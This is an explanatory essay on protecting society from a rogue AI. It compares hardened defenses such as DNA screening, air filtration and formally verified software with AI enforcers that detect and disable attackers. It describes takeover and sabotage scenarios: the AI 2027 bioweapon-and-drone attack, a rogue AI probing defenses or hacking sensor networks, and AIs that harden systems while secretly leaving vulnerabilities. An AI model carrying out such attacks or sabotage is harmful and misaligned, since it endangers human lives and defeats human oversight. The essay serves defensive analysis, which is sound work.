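# Hardened societal defenses and AI enforcers as protection against rogue AI

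## Two ways to protect people from a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against people's interests outside anyone's control. Most work on this danger aims to prevent it. Developers try to give their systems acceptable goals, which researchers call alignment, and to keep the systems contained in case alignment fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a study of response and recovery after such a failure, treats society's ability to withstand one as the overlooked part of the subject. If a rogue AI does attack, people could still be protected in two ways. Its targets could be so hard to damage that the attack fails, or other AIs could catch the attacker, disable it and perhaps punish it.

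### One attack, two defenses

Engineered disease is a common example. In one ending of AI 2027, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. Once they have infected almost everyone, the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes that the attack would go so smoothly.

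Some defenses against this attack act on the germ. Filters and ventilation clear the air in buildings, and UVC lamps inactivate airborne germs with ultraviolet light. Sensors detect unfamiliar genetic sequences, and people who learn within hours that they are infected can stay home. A filter in a school works the same way whether a virus came from a rogue AI, a terrorist or a bat, even if nobody suspects an attack. Measures like these are hardened defenses, or barriers, which make any attacker's attack fail or do less harm without finding or fighting the attacker.

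An AI enforcer instead protects people by detecting, disabling or punishing other AIs that attack them. Before the release, an enforcer might notice unusual orders for synthetic DNA, trace them to the AI that placed them, and cut that AI off from its computers. It might have little time to do this, because Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that a person could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and receive the product within five days. After the release, an enforcer could not cure anyone, but it might still stop the chemical spray and ground the drones. If the rogue AI expected this response, it might not attack at all.

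Buterin also observes that an artificial plague, unlike a nuclear weapon, can be released without anyone being able to tell who made it. This doesn't affect the filter, but it could make the enforcer useless, because the enforcer has to identify which of perhaps millions of running AIs to disable.

### Bars and guards

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people could leave an AI with fewer workable ways to go rogue. His comparison of the AI's surroundings to a prison helps distinguish the two approaches. The guards provide oversight, since their job is to notice bad behavior and respond to it. The bars on the cell are a more static way of hardening the environment. A prisoner can bribe, trick or outrun a guard. He can't do that to a steel bar, but he can cut through it with a hacksaw without setting off an alarm.

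Carlsmith extends the idea from the AI laboratory to the outside world. His list of ways to harden the world includes better cybersecurity and biosecurity, more resistance to manipulation, and tighter protection of critical infrastructure. A less obvious item is an economy already filled with honest and competent actors, which leaves a rogue AI fewer easy advantages. He also includes better coordination for detecting and responding to rogue AIs, although an AI that does this work is an enforcer rather than a barrier, even if it operates worldwide.

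A useful test for borderline cases is whether the measure would still work if nobody ever learned who the attacker was.

An AI that finds and patches software flaws is a tool for building barriers, even if it is very capable. When it closes a hole in a hospital's software, the patch keeps out every intruder who would have used that hole, and the AI never has to confront them. But people still have to trust the AI that builds the barrier, even if the finished barrier is static. Carlsmith warns that AIs used to harden an environment might deliberately leave vulnerabilities in it.

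A sensor that detects a pathogen and triggers a quarantine is harder to classify. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes something similar in a story set in 2042. When a new virus appears, owners of pocket air testers download an update that detects it. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Together with heavy air filtering, this brings the average number of people each infected person infects below one, and the outbreak dies out. This too counts as a barrier, because both the sensor and the response target the virus. But it has some of a guard's weaknesses, since it has to recognize the threat in time and people have to act on the warning. An attacker could get past it by designing a germ the sensor misses or by persuading people to ignore the beep, and neither would work on a filter.

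### Denial and punishment

The third awkward case, an AI that shuts down an attacker's servers, needs another distinction, which comes from the Cold War. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out to join two ideas that military writers had kept apart. Deterrence works on an opponent's intentions by making an attack seem not worthwhile, while defense reduces the opponent's ability to do harm if deterrence fails. He then divided deterrence into two kinds, a division later writers adopted. Denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, and punishment does so by threatening retaliation. Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, credits Snyder with being the first to see the difference between denial and punishment, in an article two years before the book.

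Snyder's two abilities can come apart. A country may be able to hold off an invasion and have no means of devastating the invader's homeland, or the reverse. To compare them, he proposed that planners minimize a sum, which in symbols is

*p* × *C* + *B*

where *p* is the probability of an attack, *C* is the damage the attack would do, and *B* is what the preparations cost. A threat of punishment can lower only *p*. Denial can lower both *p* and *C*, because an attack that will probably fail is less tempting and also does less harm if it comes anyway. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, make the same point about modern forces: the means of denial stay useful once deterrence has failed. The price is in *B*. Putting filters in every building costs a great deal, whether or not anyone attacks.

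Barriers deter by denial, but enforcers don't fit neatly under punishment. A filter carries no threat of punishment, so any discouragement it produces is denial. *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study of deterrence between states, notes that pure denial may be impossible to distinguish from defense.

AI enforcers can use denial as well as punishment. Zilincik and Sweijs define denial as frustrating an adversary's military power, which includes destroying that power before the adversary can use it. One of their examples is Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iranian nuclear facilities. By the same reasoning, an AI that shuts down a rogue AI's servers to stop an attack is using denial. It is also an enforcer, because it had to find the servers first. It would be punishing the rogue AI if it deleted the remaining copies after the attack had failed, in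 order to carry out a threat. Even that is partly denial, because a deleted copy cannot attack again.

An enforcer, unlike a barrier, can therefore deter a rogue AI as well as stop it. The value of deterrence depends on what the AI wants and whether it believes the threat. Carlsmith wants people to be very wary of punishing AIs at all, on both moral and prudential grounds.

### Defensive acceleration

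Buterin has built a program around the first kind of protection. In *My techno-optimism* he called it d/acc, for defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, preferring those that do so without centralizing power. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster progress in nearly all technology. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to an older proposal, differential technology development, whose supporters want to speed up technologies that favor the defender and hold back those that favor the attacker.

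Buterin's argument is political as much as technical. His favorite example is Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and the cantons keep much of the power. He thinks the opposite happened on the open Eurasian steppe. Where defense is easy, people have less need to give a strong protector power over them. He applies this to computers too. The more secure the internet is, the less need there is to violate people's privacy to catch individual hackers. In his January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc*, he describes the aim as safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

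In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin writes that defense should be more about "armor the sheep" and less about "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every threat takes a dominant power that watches everyone, and a strong AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. This is a good objection to a single global enforcer, but it is weaker against many enforcers with different owners, which would be closer to the dispersed power Buterin wants. He would like people to have protective AIs on their own devices, loyal to them, that check incoming messages for manipulation.

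The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling is that it may take too long. Building defenses throughout the world might work over fifty years, but some people in AI safety expect human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, about three years after that. He answered in *d/acc* with two proposals. One is legal liability, which could reach even the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and then uses to do catastrophic harm. A power company that might have to pay for such an attack has a reason to secure its systems beforehand. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This would slow every large AI at once, including any that are defending people, so it differs from both hardened defenses and AI enforcers.

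The vocabulary has shifted more recently. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a May podcast, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that give people safety and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom or agency. This definition still reflects the old concern with the protector's power.

### Resilience as official policy

Official and scientific bodies tend to speak of resilience, which covers more than barriers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines societal resilience as the ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of its examples. Barriers help society resist harms and absorb some of their effects, while recovery begins after a barrier has failed.

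They judge resilience efforts so far to be uneven and largely untested, which should temper confidence in barriers. Much of what engineers know about filters, backup power or vaccines comes from accidents and natural outbreaks, but a rogue AI could study the defenses and attack the weakest point.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) is slightly more hopeful. It says that ongoing research and case studies of AI incidents have improved understanding of what works, but that preparing for unknown future incidents is difficult. It considers work on the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's model Mythos particularly urgent, as practice for the next generation of such threats. One of its goals is to tilt the "offence-defence" balance toward safety, often with AI systems that specialize in defense. Such systems could fit either approach, since one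 might harden defenses by patching software and another might act as an enforcer by hunting intruders.

### When the attacker is stronger

The offense-defense balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier with a given technology when both sides put in equal effort. The condition of equal effort is important because a rogue AI might put in far more effort than the people and machines opposing it. A protector is outmatched when it is less capable than the attacker, whether in skill, speed, resources or numbers.

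When technology favors defense, a defender can hold off a stronger attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of effort on defense cancels five units on attack. The defender then holds until the attacker puts in more than five times as much effort. If the ratio is reversed, the defender loses even to a somewhat weaker attacker. Carlsmith doubts that a defensive advantage will be enough against a superintelligence. Unless the technology strongly favors defense, he expects that hardening the world against such an attacker would itself take superhuman ability.

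In a 2024 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin discussed how far a protector AI might fall behind a rogue one. If every AI's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay fixed, so an AI that is twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic discovery that lets one AI find all the other improvements before anyone else does.

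How well barriers and enforcers hold up against a stronger attacker depends a lot on whether they fail gradually or suddenly. In a gradual failure, protection shrinks in step with the attacker's advantage, as when a filter that used to stop nearly all of a germ stops only half of a nastier one. In a sudden failure, protection collapses once the advantage passes a certain size, as when a guard loses a fight and can no longer protect anyone. Barriers can also fail suddenly, because a single flaw in software that runs on a million machines can open all of them on the same day.

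The answer may also depend on whether people hope to keep control or only to survive. Buterin treats doom and irreversible disempowerment as separate dangers, and he illustrates the second with Iain Banks's Culture novels. People in the Culture live for centuries in comfort, but superintelligent Minds run everything, and to Buterin the people look like pets.

Barriers mostly help people survive. Clean air and stored food keep people alive but don't stop an AI from buying up companies, swaying elections or taking command of an army. Secure software and resistance to manipulation do more to keep people in control, but an AI can gain a lot of power without breaking into anything. Enforcers could in principle protect institutions as well as lives, for instance by exposing an AI that secretly controls a ministry. But an enforcer strong enough to beat a powerful rogue AI is probably also strong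 enough to rule the people it protects. Buterin made a similar point about human organizations in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that giving one body all the power for the sake of safety may create a Big Brother that no one can escape.

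## Stopping engineered disease from spreading

To start an epidemic, an attacker has to make a germ, release it, and have it pass from person to person faster than people can respond. The earliest barriers rely on recognizing something dangerous, so how well they work depends on what the attacker has designed. Some later barriers, such as filters, work without identifying the germ.

### Screening DNA orders

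Laboratories usually order long stretches of DNA from companies that synthesize it. Screening software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and careful companies also check who the customer is. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from an American think tank, describes a comparison of synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic germ needs synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies worldwide make it in gene-length pieces.

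AI companies have added a barrier that comes before the DNA order. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping a malicious person, so if the model itself is the attacker, the DNA order may be the first real checkpoint.

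Screening has been mostly voluntary. On November 5, 2026 the US government issued a policy that makes it compulsory for part of the market. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen all but the shortest orders with software that a federal institute has tested. The same rule requires benchtop machines that print DNA to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

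Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), says the new regulation on synthetic DNA applies only in the United States and leaves open other ways of making a dangerous pathogen. However, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign suppliers to adopt American standards so they can sell to American customers. IFP spoke to at least one German supplier that had already started using a better screening tool for this reason.

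IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model how protection depends on the share of suppliers that screen. The modeled attacker may be deterred, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. Raising the share from 10% to 20% made hardly any difference. The benefit grew quickly once the share passed 50 to 60%, and IFP's target is 80%.

Much of that benefit comes from deterrence. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. This reasoning applies poorly to a rogue AI, which can't be imprisoned, although it might avoid attention while people could still shut it down. If the AI keeps trying anyway, the unscreened fifth of the market matters more than it would with a human criminal.

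### A test with AI-designed proteins

Most screening software checks whether a sequence resembles known threats. But a protein's effect depends largely on its shape, and AI design tools can propose unfamiliar sequences that should fold into a familiar shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a *Science* study by Microsoft researchers and several partners, tested the screening software that DNA companies use on 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and roughly 76,000 generated variants of them. The software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed thousands of the variants. The team then worked for ten months on a patch, which went to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers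 find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The patched software still missed about 3%, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

Nobody knows how many of those variants would work, since the team worked only on computers and made no proteins. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, read its results as evidence that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to get past the patched software without stopping it from working.

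They also ran a harder test, in which they cut the DNA of 5,505 of the redesigned sequences into about 700,000 short pieces and checked whether four patched tools could still recognize the threat. Two did well on pieces only 50 DNA letters long. Of the other two, one missed too many harmful sequences and one raised too many false alarms, though different versions from the same providers did better. All the tools flagged fewer pieces as the redesigned sequences became less like the originals. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched screening is effective against widely used design tools but would fail against design tools that can make working proteins with minimal resemblance to known ones.

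The quick patch is encouraging, but the people who found this gap wanted to close it, whereas a rogue AI that found one would keep quiet. A 3% miss rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts. Real attackers have not tested the system much either. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that his company had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years.

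The next step would be to screen for what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible, because only a constrained set of sequences makes working proteins, and proposes starting with toxins as the easiest targets. Wittmann and colleagues say that no such system is ready for use. An experiment in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) suggests that current tools are far from adequate. It tested three leading prediction tools on thirteen known pairings between a viral protein and the human receptor it binds to. The best tool missed four and the worst missed six. All three also failed on four mutated coronavirus proteins that other scientists had shown to bind. The sample was small, and nobody built these tools as security screens, but a useful screen would have to judge proteins that no one has seen before.

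*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free screening system and predicts that screening may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, even as advances in protein design gradually undermine it. That seems about right for human attackers, but if a rogue AI is far ahead in protein design, screening could already be ineffective when it attacks.

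### Noticing an outbreak

Once a germ is loose, people need to find out quickly. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay means about 25 times as many cases.

BioWatch, a US system for detecting airborne biological attacks, worked poorly. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2003 and placed air collectors in more than 30 cities. Workers gathered the filters, usually once a day, and laboratories tested them for a handful of known agents such as anthrax, so a warning could come a day and a half after a release. The program cost about a billion dollars in its first decade or so. None of its more than one hundred alarms came from an attack, and harmless relatives of the listed germs were a recurring cause. In *Biosurveillance* (2015), the US Government Accountability Office found that the department still lacked reliable information about what BioWatch could detect.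 By then the department had canceled a faster, automated version.

Even if BioWatch had been reliable, it could have detected only the germs on its list. It used PCR, which copies sequences the tester has specified in advance, and Buterin points out in *My response to AI 2027* that PCR therefore can't find an unknown virus. Metagenomic sequencing can, because it reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, and software then searches the results for anything unfamiliar or growing suspiciously fast.

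Wastewater is a good place to look for outbreaks because one sample covers thousands of people, who don't have to visit a doctor. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although nobody in the city had developed paralysis, but they knew which virus to look for. An unknown virus may contribute only a few of the many millions of fragments in a sample, most of which come from bacteria, so finding it early takes a great deal of sequencing. Most wastewater programs still test for a short list of known germs, and few sequence for unknown ones on a large scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test to identify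 failures in existing monitoring.

### Cleaning the air

Filters and ultraviolet lamps need no such warning. In a well-mixed room with one infectious person, the concentration of germs settles at

*concentration* = *E* / (*V* × *a*)

where *E* is the number of germs the person breathes out per hour, *V* is the volume of the room, and *a* is the number of times per hour that the equivalent of all its air is replaced or cleaned. Raising *a* from two to eight cuts the concentration by a factor of four. Fresh air, a filter or a lamp can each supply the increase. A filter traps the particles that carry germs. UVC light damages their DNA or RNA, which every virus and bacterium needs in order to multiply. Conventional UVC harms eyes and skin, so installers aim it across the top of a room, above people's heads. Far-UVC, which has a shorter wavelength, penetrates skin much less and can shine on the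 air that people are breathing.

The best-known trial of ultraviolet lamps took place in schools near Philadelphia. *The Environmental Control of Epidemic Contagion* (Wells, Wells and Wilder, 1942) reports that during a measles epidemic in 1941, about 54% of susceptible children in ordinary classrooms caught the disease, against about 13% in classrooms with the lamps. For *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* (2009), Escombe and colleagues piped air from a hospital ward in Lima to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals became infected with the lamps off and 9.5% with them on, so the lamps cut infections roughly fourfold in both studies.

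Lamps helped much less in other trials. In rural New York schools in the 1940s, they did little to stop measles, probably because the children also shared crowded buses. Shoubridge and colleagues put lamps only in the shared areas of South Australian care homes. Their randomized trial, published in 2025, found no significant fall in its main measure of respiratory infection and a fall of about 12% in a secondary one. A lamp protects people only in the room where it hangs, and in 2026 few homes, schools or offices have germicidal lamps or ventilation close to hospital standards.

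Protective equipment can protect people wherever they go. An N95 respirator removes at least 95% of test particles if it seals against the face. One difficulty is getting people to wear protection. *Impact of Community Masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) describes a trial that promoted cloth and surgical masks in randomly chosen villages in Bangladesh. The share of people wearing a mask properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Another difficulty is supply. Early in 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. Reusable respirators would ease the shortage because each can last for months, but people need to have them before an attack.

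### Vaccines and drugs

Vaccines and drugs can protect people wherever they are, but they are usually the last defense to arrive. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine in mid-March, yet regulators in Europe and America didn't authorize any vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and a better design tool would not have shortened them much. IFP notes that although the rollout was the fastest in history, low-income countries then waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

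Feldman and Feldman want to put much more money into this stage because they don't trust filters on AI models to catch dangerous designs. They propose AI systems that design treatments on demand, and a national manufacturing network that could switch to emergency production within days. This would help a lot against a slow epidemic, but not against the silent attack in AI 2027 unless somebody had noticed the germ first.

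A vaccine also has to match the germ. *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant* (Andrews et al., 2022) estimated that about six months after two Pfizer doses, protection against symptomatic illness was 63% for the Delta variant but only 9% for Omicron. Omicron evolved naturally, but an attacker that knew which vaccines people had received could try to design a germ that evades them.

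### Whether the measures add up

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while *R* is above 1. In a population with no immunity, *R* is about 12 to 18 for measles and was about 3 for the original COVID-19 virus.

Buterin roughly guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defenses by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 and bring the reproduction number of measles down to between 0.7 and 1.0, which is why he thinks no existing airborne disease could keep spreading. The Philadelphia and Lima results make the factor of 4 believable for a room with good equipment. The factor of 3 depends on people learning within hours that they are infected and then staying home, which no country has achieved on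 a large scale.

The estimate also assumes that the measures are everywhere. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor *k* but covers only a share *c* of contacts, the fraction of transmission that remains is

1 − *c* + *c*/*k*

If each measure covers half of contacts, better air reduces transmission to 62.5% of its original level, testing to 66.7% and the immune boost to 83.3%. If the three cover contacts independently of one another, together they reduce transmission to 34.7%, or by a factor of only 2.9.

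| Share of contacts each measure covers | Total cut | *R* for a disease that starts at 15 | *R* for a disease that starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 6.1 times | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 18 times | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Half coverage would be roughly enough to keep an outbreak of a disease like the original COVID-19 from growing, but a disease like measles would require about 97%. Partial adoption would therefore help considerably against moderately contagious germs, though the most contagious ones would still spread quickly.

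Assuming independence is optimistic, because the organizations that buy good filters are probably also the ones that test their staff. If all three measures cover the same half of contacts and the other half have nothing, the total cut is only 1.9 times, and even the disease that started at 3 infections per case keeps spreading at 1.6. The calculation also assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but people spend much of their time at home with the same few others. Finally, it assumes that a quarter of the germs means a quarter of the infections. This holds for small doses but not large ones. A common model puts the chance of infection at 1 − *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the average number of infectious doses a person inhales, so someone who would have inhaled eight doses and now inhales two still has an 86% chance.

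An *R* below 1 also doesn't protect the people whom the attacker infects directly. If *R* stays at 15/18, each initial case leads to six cases, including itself. An attacker that initially infected 100,000 people would therefore cause about 600,000 infections in total, which would be terrible but very far from extinction.

### What a cleverer designer can get around

DNA screening and vaccines both depend on guessing what the attacker will make, so they work less well against a cleverer attacker. Sequencing wastewater requires less guessing, but software still has to identify which unfamiliar sequences are worrying. Filters, ultraviolet lamps and respirators require only the assumption that the germ travels through the air.

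Buterin's factor of 18 mixes the two. His quarantine factor depends on a test that recognizes the infection. If the attacker designs a germ that the test misses, the total reduction falls from a factor of 18 to 6. If the germ also defeats the immune boost, only the factor of 4 from cleaner air remains. That would still lower a disease's reproduction number from 3 to 0.75, but a disease that started at 15 would spread at 3.75, faster than the original COVID-19 did with no defenses. Clean air alone is therefore not enough against a very contagious germ, though disguising the germ weakens it less than the other defenses.

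A more capable attacker could still make a germ more contagious, release it in more places, or switch to another kind of weapon. It might also attack the defenses themselves. Buterin says his countermeasures work only if the AI does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. A filter with a simple motor is hard to hack, but a worldwide network of sensors that tells people when to stay home is a much better target, and how well it protects people depends on how secure its software is.

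## Securing software and encryption against a smarter attacker

An AI that can take over the software behind hospitals, banks and disease sensors may not need to release a pathogen. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* argues that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense, but many security professionals doubt that defenders can ever get ahead of attackers. They hope at most to patch vulnerabilities quickly and to deter attacks by keeping a stock of vulnerabilities in other people's systems.

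Buterin's argument depends on developers being able to check their code before attackers see it. If good bug-finding AIs are available to everyone, a developer can run one on each new version and fix what it finds before release. An attacker with a better AI would then have few bugs left to find. Buterin concedes that in the short term, a superintelligent bug finder that only the attacker has would find plenty. He also cites a long decline in the number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, although his trend line comes from an AI-generated survey.

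### Finding the bugs first

Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable bugs and its developer finds 99% of them, leaving ten. An attacker that can find every bug has ten to use, while one with a 50% chance of finding each has about five. The extra skill gains the attacker little, which supports Buterin. But a single bug is often enough to break in, and even the weaker attacker has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of the ten. To be safe, the developer has to find nearly every bug.

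AI has made both attackers and defenders much better at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at", including major encryption libraries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a defensive program in which Claude searches widely used open-source software for flaws and outside security firms help check what it finds. Maintainers get private notice and time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

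Small teams can also use AI to find bugs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into a language for writing proofs. By November they had covered 16% of it and collected 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash the program or corrupt its memory. Ordinary testing had missed a lot, even though Python is more than thirty years old and has millions of users. These results show that defenders can find bugs quickly, but not that they are close to finding all of them.

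Some bugs are also hard to recognize because the program doesn't crash. Hospital software that lets any nurse change any patient's dose, for example, may run without errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs, meaning behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

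Buterin expects flaws of this kind to survive, because human intentions are complicated and hard to write down. He also expects bugs to persist in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features than improve security. But he thinks neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". That conclusion seems hasty, because the rules about who may update a water pump or override an alarm also depend on complicated intentions.

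### Patches that arrive late or never

Buterin's argument applies better to new software than to the software people already run. A fix protects a machine only once someone installs it, and until then publishing the fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

The WannaCry worm of 2017 is the standard example of the harm slow patching can do. Microsoft released a patch for the hole in March, and the worm spread through it around the world in May. Britain's National Audit Office found that every health-service organization it infected had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. If the number of unpatched machines halved every two weeks, about 6% would still be open after eight weeks, roughly the time between the patch and WannaCry, or more than 60,000 out of a million.

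Some machines never get a patch. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, or the owner may be afraid to restart a device that controls a factory or a power station. An AI could help by rewriting old software or by putting vulnerable devices behind a safer one, but somebody still has to give it access and accept the interruption. Faster bug-finding could even put these machines at greater risk for a while, because a rogue AI could also find bugs in abandoned software that nobody is fixing.

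Galois, a company that specializes in mathematical proofs about software, concludes in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that security should stop depending on a race to patch the next vulnerability. It wants developers to prove that their software has none.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing checks only the inputs that testers try. The proof requires a specification, which states exactly what the program must do or must never do, and a mathematical model of the machine, which defines what each instruction does.

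Suppose a program stores data in a row of 100 slots, and an attacker could take over the program by making it write to a 101st. To rule this out, the prover might show that the slot number is below 100 when the program starts, and that no step can change it from an allowed value to a forbidden one. Then no input can cause the overflow. Testing could never establish this, because a 64-megabyte input file can take more than 2^500,000,000 different forms.

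Proofs like this used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart) with about 8,700 lines of code. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind it, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new tools, and that repeating it would take less than ten. The verification alone took 20 person-years, which is the figure in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

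Anthropic and its partner Theorem spent a few weeks on a project in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries that developers had already been testing with random inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs built from those libraries, the proofs show that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof and says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random testing had missed. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured files.

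The speedup is real, but the two projects proved different things. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes "and nothing more". The library proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, which are among the most useful bugs to an attacker, but a library proved this way could still give wrong answers. These proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip, whereas most servers use x86 chips. Proofs about pieces of x86 code, such as encryption routines, have existed for years. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents what its developers believe is the first published proof covering the entire run of an x86 Linux program.

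In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google verified the code library of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. They proved the absence of crashes as well as security properties such as forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a model of the chip that people have to trust.

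Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI that wrote it makes things up. But the checker can't verify that the specification is the right one, so an AI that helps write specifications needs more trust than one that only writes proofs. Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model.

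A proof's model of the machine can also be wrong. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in common processors that let one program read another's secrets by timing the chip's operations. A software proof that assumed the chip kept those secrets apart would still have been valid, but it would not have protected against these attacks. Buterin accepts that hardware needs verification too, and wants factories for critical chips to build it into manufacturing. A proof about Signal's library also can't protect messages from spyware that reads the phone's screen.

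For now, proofs suit small, important pieces of software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as lower-risk targets, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions. Some verified code is already in wide use. For example, Firefox and Linux include parts of the encryption library described in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. A verified core can also limit the damage from bugs elsewhere. Proofcraft (2026) announced in August that it had completed the proof that the seL4 kernel isolates programs from one another on 64-bit ARM chips. This isolation prevents a break-in to an unimportant program from spreading to a critical one.

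In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) consider absolute security neither achievable nor affordable. They recommend designing systems to keep their essential functions running during an attack and recover afterward. Buterin's claim looks plausible for a small core of software that developers can prove correct. Li and Zhu's advice is safer for everything built around that core, including the systems nobody patches.

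### Limits that intelligence cannot escape

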